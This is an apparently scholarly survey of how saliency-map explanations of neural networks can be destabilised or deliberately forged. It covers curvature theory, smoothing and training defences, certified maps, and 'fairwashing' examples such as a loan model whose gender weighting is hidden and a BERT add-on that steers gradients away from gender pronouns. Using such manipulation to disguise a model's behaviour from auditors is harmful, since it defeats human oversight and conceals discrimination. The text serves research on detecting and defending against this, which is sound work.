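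$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta, \qquad \nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

If $\delta$ is perpendicular to the gradient, the first expression is zero, but $H\delta$ can still be large. An image with $d$ pixel values has $d-1$ independent such directions, so someone who wants to change the map without changing the output has many to choose from.

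Ghorbani and colleagues use the Hessian to explain why images with many pixels have fragile maps. In a linear model, $H$ is zero and the gradient never changes. The simplest model with a nonzero Hessian is a single smooth neuron, $f(x) = g(w\cdot x)$, where every pixel's score changes by the fraction

$$\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\;(w\cdot\delta).$$

Suppose each pixel value may change by at most $\varepsilon$. The fraction is largest when each change has the same sign as the pixel's weight, and $w\cdot\delta$ is then $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal in size and their squares add up to 1, that sum is $\sqrt{d}$. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel and $w\cdot\delta$ is typically about $\varepsilon$. In this model, a designed change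 is therefore almost 400 times as effective as noise of the same size.

A single neuron can't reproduce the actual attacks, though. All its scores change by the same factor, so the change cancels when Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by its total. The $\delta$ that changes the scores most also changes the output most. Neither has to be true of a network with several neurons. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changes the map most and the direction that changes the class score most, and they describe the two as orthogonal. Two random directions in a space with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, are usually within a degree or two of a right angle. The finding therefore shows little more than that the two directions are unrelated, although that is enough for an attack.

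They also cite the more stable maps on CIFAR-10 as evidence that maps are less fragile when images have fewer pixels. But they used a different network for those images, so the number of pixels was not the only difference.

The Hessian may explain why integrated gradients was the hardest method to disturb in their tests. If the image moves by $\delta$, the point a quarter of the way from the reference point to the image moves by only $\delta/4$, so the gradients along the path change less than the gradient at the image. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) derives upper bounds for a one-layer network, and in these bounds averaging the gradients along the path halves the contribution of the second derivatives. However, integrated gradients also multiplies by the distance from the reference point, which adds another term, so it is not always the steadier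 method.

The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere, because the network is linear within each region. The approximation then predicts no change at all until the input crosses into another region, where the gradient jumps. A search for a damaging $\delta$ has no slope to follow in such a network. Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues therefore searched on a copy of the network with a smooth function in place of ReLU, and then tested the altered images on the original. The smooth function is

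$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

It is close to ReLU if $\beta$ is large, and it bends more gently if $\beta$ is small.

### The surface of constant output

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. All the images for which the network returns the same number form a surface in input space. The output doesn't change along this surface, so the gradient is perpendicular to it. The gradient therefore keeps the same direction where the surface is flat, but changes direction a lot over a short distance where the surface bends sharply.

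The network that returns the brighter of two pixels, $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, shows this in two dimensions. The images with an output of 0.51 form two straight arms that meet at a right angle at $(0.51, 0.51)$. The two similar images from before, $(0.51, 0.50)$ and $(0.50, 0.51)$, lie on different arms, and the path along the arms from one to the other, around the corner, is only 0.02 long. The gradient turns by 90 degrees at the corner, where the curvature is infinite.

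For networks with softplus instead of ReLU, the curvature is finite and limits how far the map can move:

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

- $p$ and $p_0$ are two inputs with exactly the same output.
- $n(p) = \nabla f(p)/\|\nabla f(p)\|$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
- $d_g(p, p_0)$ is the length of the shortest route between the two inputs along the surface.
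- $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface near $p$, that is, the fastest rate at which $n$ turns per unit of distance.
- $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights and on how short the gradient can become.

The bound applies within a ball around $p$, assuming that the part of the surface inside the ball is in one piece and that the gradient's length there never falls below some positive number.

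The proof starts from the second derivative of softplus, which is proportional to $\beta$. The chain rule combines these second derivatives with the weights of all layers, so the size of the Hessian is at most $\beta$ times a constant. The curvature of the surface is the Hessian's effect along the surface divided by the length of the gradient, so this length must not approach zero. Integrating this curvature along the shortest path on the surface gives the bound.

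Replacing ReLU by softplus in the two-pixel network rounds off the corner. The table shows the gradient at each image and the output, which is the same for both.

| Function | Gradient at (0.51, 0.50) | Gradient at (0.50, 0.51) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.510 |
| Softplus, β = 1,000 | (1.000, 0.000) | (0.000, 1.000) | 0.510 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) | 0.513 |
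| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 0.574 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | 1.198 |

The largest curvature in this example is about $0.71\,\beta$. For $\beta = 10$, the bound allows $n$ to change by up to 0.10, and $n$ changes by almost exactly that much. For $\beta = 1{,}000$, the bound allows a change of more than 10, although two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart.

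The bound is probably just as uninformative for most deep networks, because $C$ contains the product of the sizes of all the weight matrices. It is more useful for explaining what makes maps unstable. If a surface has many folds, two nearly identical images can be far apart along it, and then even moderate curvature allows very different maps. Lowering $\beta$ reduces the possible curvature. The theorem covers only the gradient map, but Dombrowski and colleagues expect similar results for methods such as LRP, because smoothing helped those too.

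### Smoothing only the explanation

Their remedy, called β-smoothing, leaves the network's predictions unchanged and computes the saliency map on a copy with softplus in place of ReLU. They found that a $\beta$ of around 1 works well. For images they had already manipulated, lowering $\beta$ brought back the map of the original image with all six methods they tested.

SmoothGrad had a similar effect as they increased the noise, and for a single neuron they prove why. The slope of ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Its average over noisy copies of an input is therefore the probability that a noisy copy is positive. If the noise has a logistic distribution, a bell curve close to the normal one, this probability equals the slope of softplus. With weights $w$, this gives

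$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\nabla\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot(x-\epsilon))\big] = \nabla\, \mathrm{softplus}_{\beta/\|w\|}(w\cdot x),$$

where $\beta$ on the right-hand side sets how narrow the noise distribution is. The proof assumes that the noise is also logistic in the direction of $w$. Independent logistic noise on each pixel has the right spread in that direction but a slightly different shape, so with several pixels the equality is only approximate. In the two-pixel network, SmoothGrad with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 gives $(0.528, 0.472)$ at the first image, close to the softplus result for $\beta = 10$. For deeper networks there is no proof, and Dombrowski and colleagues report only that the two methods produce visually similar maps.

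An attacker who knows about the smoothing can try to manipulate the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this on 100 images. The smoothed maps mostly ended up less similar to the attacker's target than ordinary maps, and the changes to the images were about as visible or more so. β-smoothing and SmoothGrad gave comparable protection. The paper shows these results only as plots, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. For most methods, the attack ran for 500 steps or fewer on smoothed maps, compared with 1,500 on ordinary ones. Some of the gain could come from this shorter attack, although a smooth function may take fewer steps to attack.

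The advantage of β-smoothing over SmoothGrad is that it takes less computation. It needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input and typically uses 10 to 50 copies.

One objection is that the smoothed copy differs from the network that made the prediction. In the table, $\beta = 1$ more than doubles the output. At the image $(1, 0)$, the same copy gives the black pixel a score of 0.27, although brightening that pixel does not change the original network's output until the pixel is fully white. Something similar happens in real networks. For DenseNet-121, Dombrowski and colleagues had to use larger values of $\beta$ in their search because smaller ones produced maps that did not resemble the original's.

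One reply is that the smoothed map shows a different property of the deployed network, the average sensitivity of its output in a neighbourhood of the image. The theorem supports this reading for a single neuron. For a deep network, a user can test it by running SmoothGrad on the deployed network for a sample of images and comparing the maps with those from β-smoothing. If they agree, β-smoothing can replace SmoothGrad with less computation, but otherwise its map describes only the smoothed copy of the network. Another way to meet the objection is to deploy a smooth network, so that the map and the prediction come from the same model.

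### Training networks with low curvature

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, built such networks. They measure curvature as the size of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, so that multiplying a function by 10 doesn't make it count as more curved. For a small change $\delta$, the gradient changes by at most about this fraction of its length:

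$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|} \;\lesssim\; \|\delta\|\; \mathcal{C}_f(x), \qquad \mathcal{C}_f(x) \approx \frac{\|H\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

Computing the Hessian during training takes a lot of computation, so the method penalises an upper bound built from quantities for each layer. One of these is the $\beta$ of the layer's softplus function, which the network learns along with its weights. The method also subtracts $\log 2/\beta$ from softplus so that it returns 0 for an input of 0. Without this correction, the output grows without limit as $\beta$ falls, and the excess builds up from layer to layer. In the two-pixel network with $\beta = 1$, the correction lowers the output from 1.198 to 0.505, close to the original 0.51. The other parts of the method limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input.

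The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The gradient penalty discourages large gradients during training, and adversarial training uses images altered to mislead the network.

| Training | Average curvature | Accuracy | Time per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 270.9 | 77.4% | about 100 s |
| Softplus with weight decay | 70.4 | 77.4% | about 100 s |
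| Low-curvature network | 69.5 | 77.3% | about 160 s |
| Gradient penalty | 89.5 | 77.2% | about 270 s |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 25.3 | 77.3% | about 350 s |
| Adversarial training | 63.8 | 77.0% | about 500 s |

For an input change of length 0.001, the formula limits the gradient's relative change to about 27 per cent at the standard network's average curvature and 2.5 per cent at the lowest average in the table. In tests with random noise, the low-curvature models' gradients were about ten times steadier than the standard models'. Softplus with weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large weights, reduces the curvature almost as much as the low-curvature network without taking longer to train. The low-curvature network is worthwhile mainly when combined with the gradient penalty.

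Accuracy hardly changed, which is encouraging, but these results don't show how well such networks resist deliberate manipulation, because random noise is a milder test than a designed change. Srinivas and colleagues also measure the gradient of the training loss, which combines the scores of all classes, whereas most saliency maps explain the score of one class.

### Penalising changes in the map

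Training can also penalise instability in the maps themselves. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty to the training loss that uses integrated gradients to measure how much small changes to an image can affect the attribution. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) instead penalises changes in class activation maps. These maps, a predecessor of Grad-CAM, combine the grids of the last convolutional layer using the network's classification weights.

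They also prove that this kind of penalty protects the prediction. Suppose each class has its own map and every map satisfies completeness. To make a network classify a monkey as a fish, an attacker must close the gap between the outputs for "monkey" and "fish". The totals of the two maps must then together change by at least that gap, so the maps must change too. If training keeps both maps from changing that much, the attack can't succeed. Keeping only the correct class's map stable doesn't give this protection, because the attacker can still raise the output for "fish".

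Boopathy and colleagues compared the two approaches on MNIST by searching for changes to the images that disturb the class activation map. The table gives the rank correlation between the maps before and after the change, averaged over 200 images. They trained the networks to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Training | Change of 0.1 | Change of 0.3 | Change of 0.4 | Accuracy on unaltered images |
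|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.797 | −0.085 | −0.085 | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 0.955 | 0.857 | 0.136 | 98.0% |
| Chen and colleagues' penalty | 0.894 | 0.278 | 0.094 | 98.5% |
| The same with adversarial training | 0.951 | 0.850 | 0.389 | 97.5% |
| Boopathy and colleagues' penalty | 0.968 | 0.913 | 0.320 | 95.0% |
| The same with adversarial training | 0.965 | 0.912 | 0.348 | 93.5% |

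The comparison is unfair to Chen and colleagues' earlier penalty. They designed it to stabilise integrated gradients, but the test measures class activation maps, which Boopathy and colleagues' method stabilises directly. Even so, the penalty with adversarial training did slightly better than Boopathy and colleagues' method at a change of 0.4, although another variant of their method reached 0.503. All the methods lost much of their stability beyond the 0.3 used in training, so a user has to know in advance how large the changes will be.

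On larger photographs, Boopathy and colleagues' penalty raised the correlation from 0.673 to 0.946 for changes of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, but accuracy fell from 77 to 66 per cent. Adversarial training alone, which does not penalise the map, achieved most of that improvement, reaching a correlation of 0.884 with an accuracy of 79 per cent.

### What adversarial training does to maps

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training can also make explanations less stable by one measure. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three image collections. With random noise that left the predicted class unchanged, the maps of the adversarially trained networks changed less. But a second measure, relative output stability, got worse. It is the largest value, over nearby images with the same predicted class, of

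$$\frac{\text{relative change in the map}}{\text{change in the class scores}}.$$

For gradient maps, it rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the maps can change noticeably even when the class scores barely change.

The measure doesn't quite support this conclusion, because adversarial training also reduces the change in the class scores. Suppose a change to the image alters an ordinary network's map by 20 per cent and its class scores by 0.4, and an adversarially trained network's map by 10 per cent and its class scores by 0.1. The ratio doubles from 0.5 to 1, although the second map changes half as much. The numerator can also be misleading, since the formula divides each pixel's change by its original saliency score. Adversarially trained networks have sparser maps, with more saliency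 scores near zero, where even a tiny change is large in relative terms. A reader who sees only the maps would probably find the noise test more relevant.

To improve the second measure, Bhusal and colleagues add a layer that slightly blurs the network's internal grids. This lowered the Fashion-MNIST value from 13.12 to 11.77 but barely changed the CIFAR-10 value, from 2.55 to 2.54. These methods can greatly reduce accuracy. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the ordinary network's accuracy was 96.3 per cent, compared with 70.8 after adversarial training and 66.6 with the blurring layer. Srinivas and colleagues lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy with adversarial training, but they used a different dataset and much milder changes.

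Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, explain why adversarially trained networks have sparse saliency maps. In a linear network with weights $w$, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the output by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore acts like a penalty on that sum.

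Suppose a disease makes one pixel brighter by 2 and another by 1, and the network's output should rise by 2. The weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.4)$ both achieve this. Adversarial training penalises the sum of absolute weights, which is 1 for the first pair and 1.2 for the second, so it favours the first pair and the map shows only one pixel. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squares, which is 1 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second, so it favours the second pair, which uses both pixels.

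Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the amount of data and the number of neurons grow, and $\varepsilon$ and the weight decay shrink at matching rates, training approaches a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it selects one that minimises

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}.$$

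The first term is the average, over the data distribution $\mu$, of the summed absolute partial derivatives. The second is a measure $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ of how large the network's weights must be, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. The theorem covers two classes and a close relative of standard adversarial training, so it doesn't directly apply to the deep networks used in practice. But the paper's experiments with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 fit the explanation. Gradients became sparser when the networks were trained against larger changes per pixel. Training against changes limited in Euclidean length, which corresponds to a different penalty, did not have this effect.

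A sparse map of such a network can thus describe the network correctly and still mislead a doctor. The second pixel in the example scores zero but carries information about the disease. The network doesn't use it because relying on it would make the network easier to attack.

### Certificates of stability

None of the training methods guarantees anything about a particular image. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, offer a guarantee for a modified form of SmoothGrad. In its simplest version, the method adds normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, marks the highest-scoring pixels in each copy, and records the share $q$ of copies in which each pixel is marked. If someone then changes the image by a $\delta$ of Euclidean length $r$, the new share $q'$ satisfies

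$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) - r/\sigma\big) \;\le\; q' \;\le\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) + r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This holds for every network, however sharply its gradient turns. The noisy copies of two similar images come from nearly the same distribution, so averages over them can't differ much.

Suppose one pixel is marked in 95 per cent of the copies and another in 5 per cent. After a change of length $\sigma$, the first share is still at least 74 per cent and the second at most 26 per cent. The first pixel is guaranteed to stay ahead for any change shorter than $1.645\,\sigma$. Applying this to all pixels gives a minimum number that must remain in the top group. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* uses the same principle to certify pixels individually. In practice one estimates the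 shares from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

The guaranteed size can be very small. With $\sigma = 0.15$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit in the example is a length of about 0.25. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour photograph, that lets each value change by about a sixth of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Attacks in the literature often change each value by up to 8 steps. More noise extends the guarantee, but the map then averages over images that look less like the original.

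### Stable maps and faithful maps

A certificate bounds how much the map can change, but separate evidence is needed to establish that a stable map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the network uses.

Bhusal and colleagues looked for such evidence by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours. If a map is faithful, accuracy should drop quickly as these pixels are removed. For gradient maps on CIFAR-10, the score for this drop rose from 0.20 in the ordinary network to 0.23 after adversarial training and 0.24 with the blurring layer. For integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 0.32 to 0.31 and 0.28. These differences are small, and they are between different networks. A network that relies on few pixels may lose more accuracy than another when those pixels are removed, even if both networks' maps are equally correct.

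They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust in the network's classification averaged 2.02 with the ordinary network's maps, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with the blurring layer. Some participants said the maps from the network with the blurring layer matched the object better, but that doesn't show that the maps are faithful.

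The risks of a stabilising method depend on whether it changes the explanation or the network. β-smoothing, SmoothGrad and certified maps change the explanation, so they can hide a real jump in the network's sensitivity. A developer looking for fragile behaviour should also check the unsmoothed map. Low-curvature and adversarial training change the network. Its ordinary gradient map still describes its sensitivity exactly, and is steadier because the network itself is steadier. However, the new network may use different features and be less accurate than the original.

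These methods all address changes to the image and assume nobody has tampered with the network. A developer who can retrain the network may be able to change its saliency maps without changing its predictions. Protecting against that requires other methods, such as projecting the gradient onto the data manifold, the small part of input space where realistic images lie.

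## Models with the same predictions and different explanations

A developer who controls the network can redirect its saliency maps without altering a single image. In the simplest case there are two inputs, and the second is 0 in every example, like a corner pixel that is black in every scan. The networks

$$f(x) = x_1, \qquad g(x) = x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

then return the same output for every example. But their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 10)$, so the gradient map of $g$ ranks the corner pixel far above the only input that ever varies.

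Gradient times input gives equal maps here, because it multiplies the 10 by a pixel value of 0. This depends on the coding. If the corner pixel is always 1, the corresponding networks are

$$f(x) = x_1, \qquad g(x) = x_1 + 10\,(x_2 - 1),$$

where $g$ is the earlier network after a constant shift, with its bias changed to match. Both return 3 at $(3, 1)$, but gradient times input gives $(3, 0)$ for $f$ and $(3, 10)$ for $g$. Integrated gradients with a reference point of $(0, 0)$ gives the same two maps. Completeness holds in both cases, because $g$ returns −10 at that reference point and its output therefore rises by 13. With the reference point $(0, 1)$, which could occur in the data, both maps are $(3, 0)$.

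Such differences can also arise by accident. Training adjusts the weight on $x_2$ in proportion to the value of $x_2$, so if $x_2$ is always 0, the weight stays at its random starting value unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it.

Implementation invariance doesn't help, because it only covers networks that agree on every possible input. The first two networks disagree at $(3, 1)$, where $f$ returns 3 and $g$ returns 13. Armenta proves that two ReLU networks need only compute the same function in a small neighbourhood of a point to have the same gradient times input there, except where a neuron is at the threshold between on and off. But agreement on the data doesn't guarantee even this local agreement, since every neighbourhood of $(3, 0)$ contains points with $x_2 \neq 0$.

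### The general argument

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) extends this example to curved data. It assumes that all data lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface, the data manifold, inside an input space with a much larger number of dimensions $D$. For the small clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, it uses 30 dimensions to describe the surface around a 784-pixel image. The data then determine how the output changes in 30 directions but not in the other 754.

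The proof first chooses coordinates near a point on the manifold so that the first $d$ run along it and the remaining ones are zero on it. It then adds a term to the original network $g$:

$$\tilde g(x) = g(x_1, \dots, x_d) + \sum_{i=d+1}^{D} v_i\, x_i.$$

On the manifold, the added term is zero, so $\tilde g$ equals $g$. The derivative of $\tilde g$ in each direction that leaves the manifold is $v_i$, which one can choose freely and differently at each point of the manifold. The last step joins these local constructions into one smooth function. For any target map $h$, after suitable rescaling, the result satisfies

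$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\partial \tilde g}{\partial x_i} - h_i\right)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

at every point of the manifold. The error comes only from the $d$ directions along the manifold, and the rescaling keeps each of their squared errors below 1.

The theorem covers gradient maps, gradient times input and LRP with its basic rule. For the last two, the coordinates that leave the manifold must be nonzero, and Anders and colleagues suggest shifting the data to ensure this, as in the step from $x_2 = 0$ to $x_2 = 1$. The theorem doesn't cover integrated gradients, which they tested only in experiments. It shows that a suitable function exists, but not that training will find it.

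The bound is weaker than the abstract's phrase "arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps" suggests, because it doesn't compare the error with the size of the map. Suppose every image in the data is a uniform grey with 100 pixels, and the network outputs the average brightness. Each pixel has a gradient of 0.01. Any network that agrees with this one on grey images must have gradients that add up to 1, so no manipulation can produce a target map with −0.01 at every pixel. The closest possible map has a mean squared error of 0.0004, which is well within the bound of 0.01 but four times the mean square of the target map. A manipulator has almost complete freedom only if the target map doesn't depend much on directions along the data.

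### A loan model and a picture of the number 42

Anders and colleagues illustrate the argument with a bank that wants to hide discrimination. Its model scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and a weight of 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third input, the taxes each applicant paid, which in this example are always 0.4 times income. The expression $0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}}$ is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The weights for gender, income and taxes change from $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ to $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$.

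For a man with a scaled income of 0.5 who has paid 0.2 in taxes, gradient times input gives $(0.9, 0.05, 0)$ in the original model and $(0.9, 200.05, -200)$ in the manipulated one. On a bar chart of the manipulated model's scores, the bar for gender would be too short to see. Integrated gradients with a reference point of zero gives the same scores, although every point on its path satisfies the tax rule. A reference point that fits the data is therefore not enough to prevent manipulation when several inputs vary together.

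Someone who knew the tax rule could add the scores for income and taxes and get 0.05 in both models. The manipulation also depends on the rule being exact. If someone's recorded taxes are off by 0.001, the manipulated score changes by 1, which is more than gender contributes. Using a factor of 10 instead of 1,000 would reduce this error to 0.01, but gender would still make up 6 per cent of the total absolute weight. Real data usually lie near a manifold rather than exactly on it, which limits how far a manipulation can go without affecting predictions.

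In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) introduced the term for the risk of using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. Anders and colleagues then showed that image networks are open to the same kind of manipulation. They altered networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 so that the saliency map for every image would show the number 42. The structural similarity between the resulting maps and the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. A single altered network distorted the maps from the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients methods, and the effect extended to test images.

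The theorem guarantees exactly equal predictions on the data, but the altered networks' predictions were only close to the originals'. Anders and colleagues put the change in accuracy at about 0.2 per cent. That fits the two simpler datasets, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 92.5 per cent to between 91.5 and 92.1 per cent, depending on the explanation method they targeted.

### Projecting onto the data manifold

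If the manipulation affects only the directions that leave the data manifold, removing those directions from the explanation undoes it. Anders and colleagues split the gradient into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, and keep only the first. In the opening example, the manifold runs along $x_1$, so the gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 10)$ both become $(1, 0)$. In general, if two networks agree on the whole manifold, their outputs change equally along it, so their projected gradients are equal.

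In the loan example, the projected gradient is about $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$ for both models, and the discrimination is visible again. But taxes now have a positive score, although the honest model ignores them. Income and taxes never vary separately, so the data can't show which of them a model uses, and the projection splits the score between them.

After projection, the way gradient times input divides credit between income and taxes depends on their units. With the original units, it assigns 86 per cent of their joint contribution to income. If the bank records taxes in a unit 100 times smaller, more than 99 per cent goes to taxes. The sum for the two features stays the same. A projected map is therefore most reliable for groups of features that vary together, and can mislead someone who wants to know which feature in a group the network uses.

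In the experiments, the projected maps of the original and altered networks looked alike for the images in the 42 test. They were also less noisy than ordinary maps. Anders and colleagues say this is because training leaves the removed directions almost random. An attacker who knows about the projection can try to forge the projected map directly. When Anders and colleagues tried this, the projected maps stayed much further from the target than ordinary maps did, even when they gave the forgery more weight relative to the predictions.

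Estimating the manifold is harder. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues found each image's nearest neighbours in the training data and fitted a flat surface through them. This method failed on CIFAR-10, where even the nearest neighbours show different scenes. They instead trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it, and used the directions in which the reconstruction changes most when those numbers change. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe the task as computationally demanding and challenging for larger images such as those in ImageNet.

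The maps are guaranteed to be equal only if the estimated directions are right. The projection removes part of the true explanation if the estimate leaves out a direction in which real images vary, and a manipulator can use any direction it wrongly includes. With integrated gradients, the points on the path may also lie off the manifold. Anders and colleagues used the directions at the image itself for the whole path, which worked better in their tests but is unproven.

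### Manipulated image networks

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had already shown that such manipulation works on large image networks. They altered VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, three classifiers for ImageNet photographs, so that either LRP or Grad-CAM would produce misleading maps. In one test, they aimed to make the map highlight the edges of every photograph. In others, they aimed to lower the scores of the most important pixels or to move the centre of the map.

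The table gives the share of 10,000 validation images whose map came close enough to highlighting the edges to count as a success. Heo and colleagues set the threshold themselves and computed the LRP and gradient scores at a late layer of the network rather than at the pixels.

| Network | Method the alteration targeted | Grad-CAM misled | LRP misled | Gradient map misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
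| VGG19 | LRP | 0.8% | 87.5% | 66.8% |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 42.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 81.8% | 0.4% | 92.1% |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 35.7% | 26.6% | 88.2% |

Heo and colleagues emphasise that fooling one method can fool others, but the table shows that this works mainly in one direction. Networks altered to fool LRP usually fooled gradient maps too, and sometimes Grad-CAM, but networks altered to fool Grad-CAM hardly affected LRP. An auditor who checked both LRP and Grad-CAM would have noticed a conflict in most of these cases.

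They also tried to swap the explanations for two classes, using composite images that contained an elephant and a fire engine. On VGG19, altering the network to mislead LRP made the map for "African elephant" resemble the original map for "fire engine" in 94.5 per cent of 200 test images. On DenseNet121, the swap almost always failed. So a specific false explanation seems harder to produce than an uninformative one, at least on some networks.

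According to the text, accuracy for the top prediction fell by around two percentage points. Individual losses range from 0.2 to 3.1 points, so some of the altered networks were noticeably worse. A buyer who never saw the original network would have no reason to be suspicious of the lower accuracy.

Heo and colleagues tested whether altering DenseNet121 had changed what the network relied on, in which case its new map would be correct. They removed pixels in the order given by different maps. Removing the pixels that the original map ranked highest harmed the predictions of the original and altered networks almost equally. Removing those that the altered network's map ranked highest harmed both networks' predictions less than removing random pixels did. The altered network therefore still relied on the same parts of the image, although its map highlighted other parts.

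SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. To get a convincing false map on VGG19, they had to let top-five accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the top five predictions) fall by about 10 percentage points. They attribute this to SmoothGrad averaging the gradient over many points, which means the network has to change over a larger region.

### Manipulated text models

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) took a more direct approach with language models by adding the outputs of a second, smaller network to the original model's. The second network gives nearly the same score to every answer, so it hardly affects the prediction, but its scores change steeply with irrelevant words.

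A function can be almost constant and still have steep slopes. For example, $0.01\sin(1000\,x_2)$ never exceeds 0.01 in size, but its derivative reaches 10. Adding it to a model that outputs $x_1$ barely changes the output, but the gradient map can then rank $x_2$ far above $x_1$.

Wang and colleagues tested this on versions of the language model BERT that judge the sentiment of film reviews, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and answer questions about a text. The second network steered the explanations towards either the first word or common words such as "the" and "of". The merged sentiment model gave the same prediction as the original for 99 per cent of the examples. The only noticeable drop in performance was in one version of the question-answering model, where exactly correct answers fell from 77.0 to 73.4 per cent.

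The table shows how often the first word received the highest score, before and after the manipulation. The paper's "gradient" method is a form of gradient times input.

| Task | Gradient times input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3% → 99.5% | 7.9% → 98.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Sentence pairs | 0.6% → 98.3% | 1.1% → 97.1% | 0.3% → 2.5% |
| Question answering | 0.5% → 49.0% | 0.4% → 62.7% | 5.6% → 5.6% |

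SmoothGrad gave little protection here, unlike on VGG19. The second network had learned to produce misleading gradients for any input, so averaging over noisy copies of an input mostly averaged misleading gradients.

Completeness explains the resistance of integrated gradients better than implementation invariance, which Wang and colleagues credit because the merged and original models are almost equivalent. Implementation invariance can't be the whole reason, since gradient times input satisfies it too and was the easiest to mislead. Completeness requires the scores that integrated gradients assigns to the added network to sum to the change in that network's output between the reference point and the input. If the output is nearly constant, the sum is small, and a word that receives nearly all of it also has a small score. In the sine example, integrated gradients with a reference point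 of zero gives $x_2$ a score of at most 0.01.

This protection fails if the added function changes between the reference point and the input, as $10(x_2 - 1)$ does between 0 and 1. It also fails if large positive and negative scores cancel, as in the loan example. Wang and colleagues weakened it by also reducing the original model's gradients. The first word then received the highest integrated-gradients score in 47.8 per cent of the sentiment examples, but still in only 5.6 per cent of the sentence pairs.

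A further test used a model trained to distinguish biographies of surgeons from those of physicians. The training data had few female surgeons and few male physicians so that the model would rely on gender. In the original model, gradient times input scored gender pronouns 15 per cent above the average word. After the manipulation, it scored them 56 per cent below average, while integrated gradients still scored them well above average. The added network had been built for film reviews, so a developer could reuse one such network to hide bias in several models from auditors.

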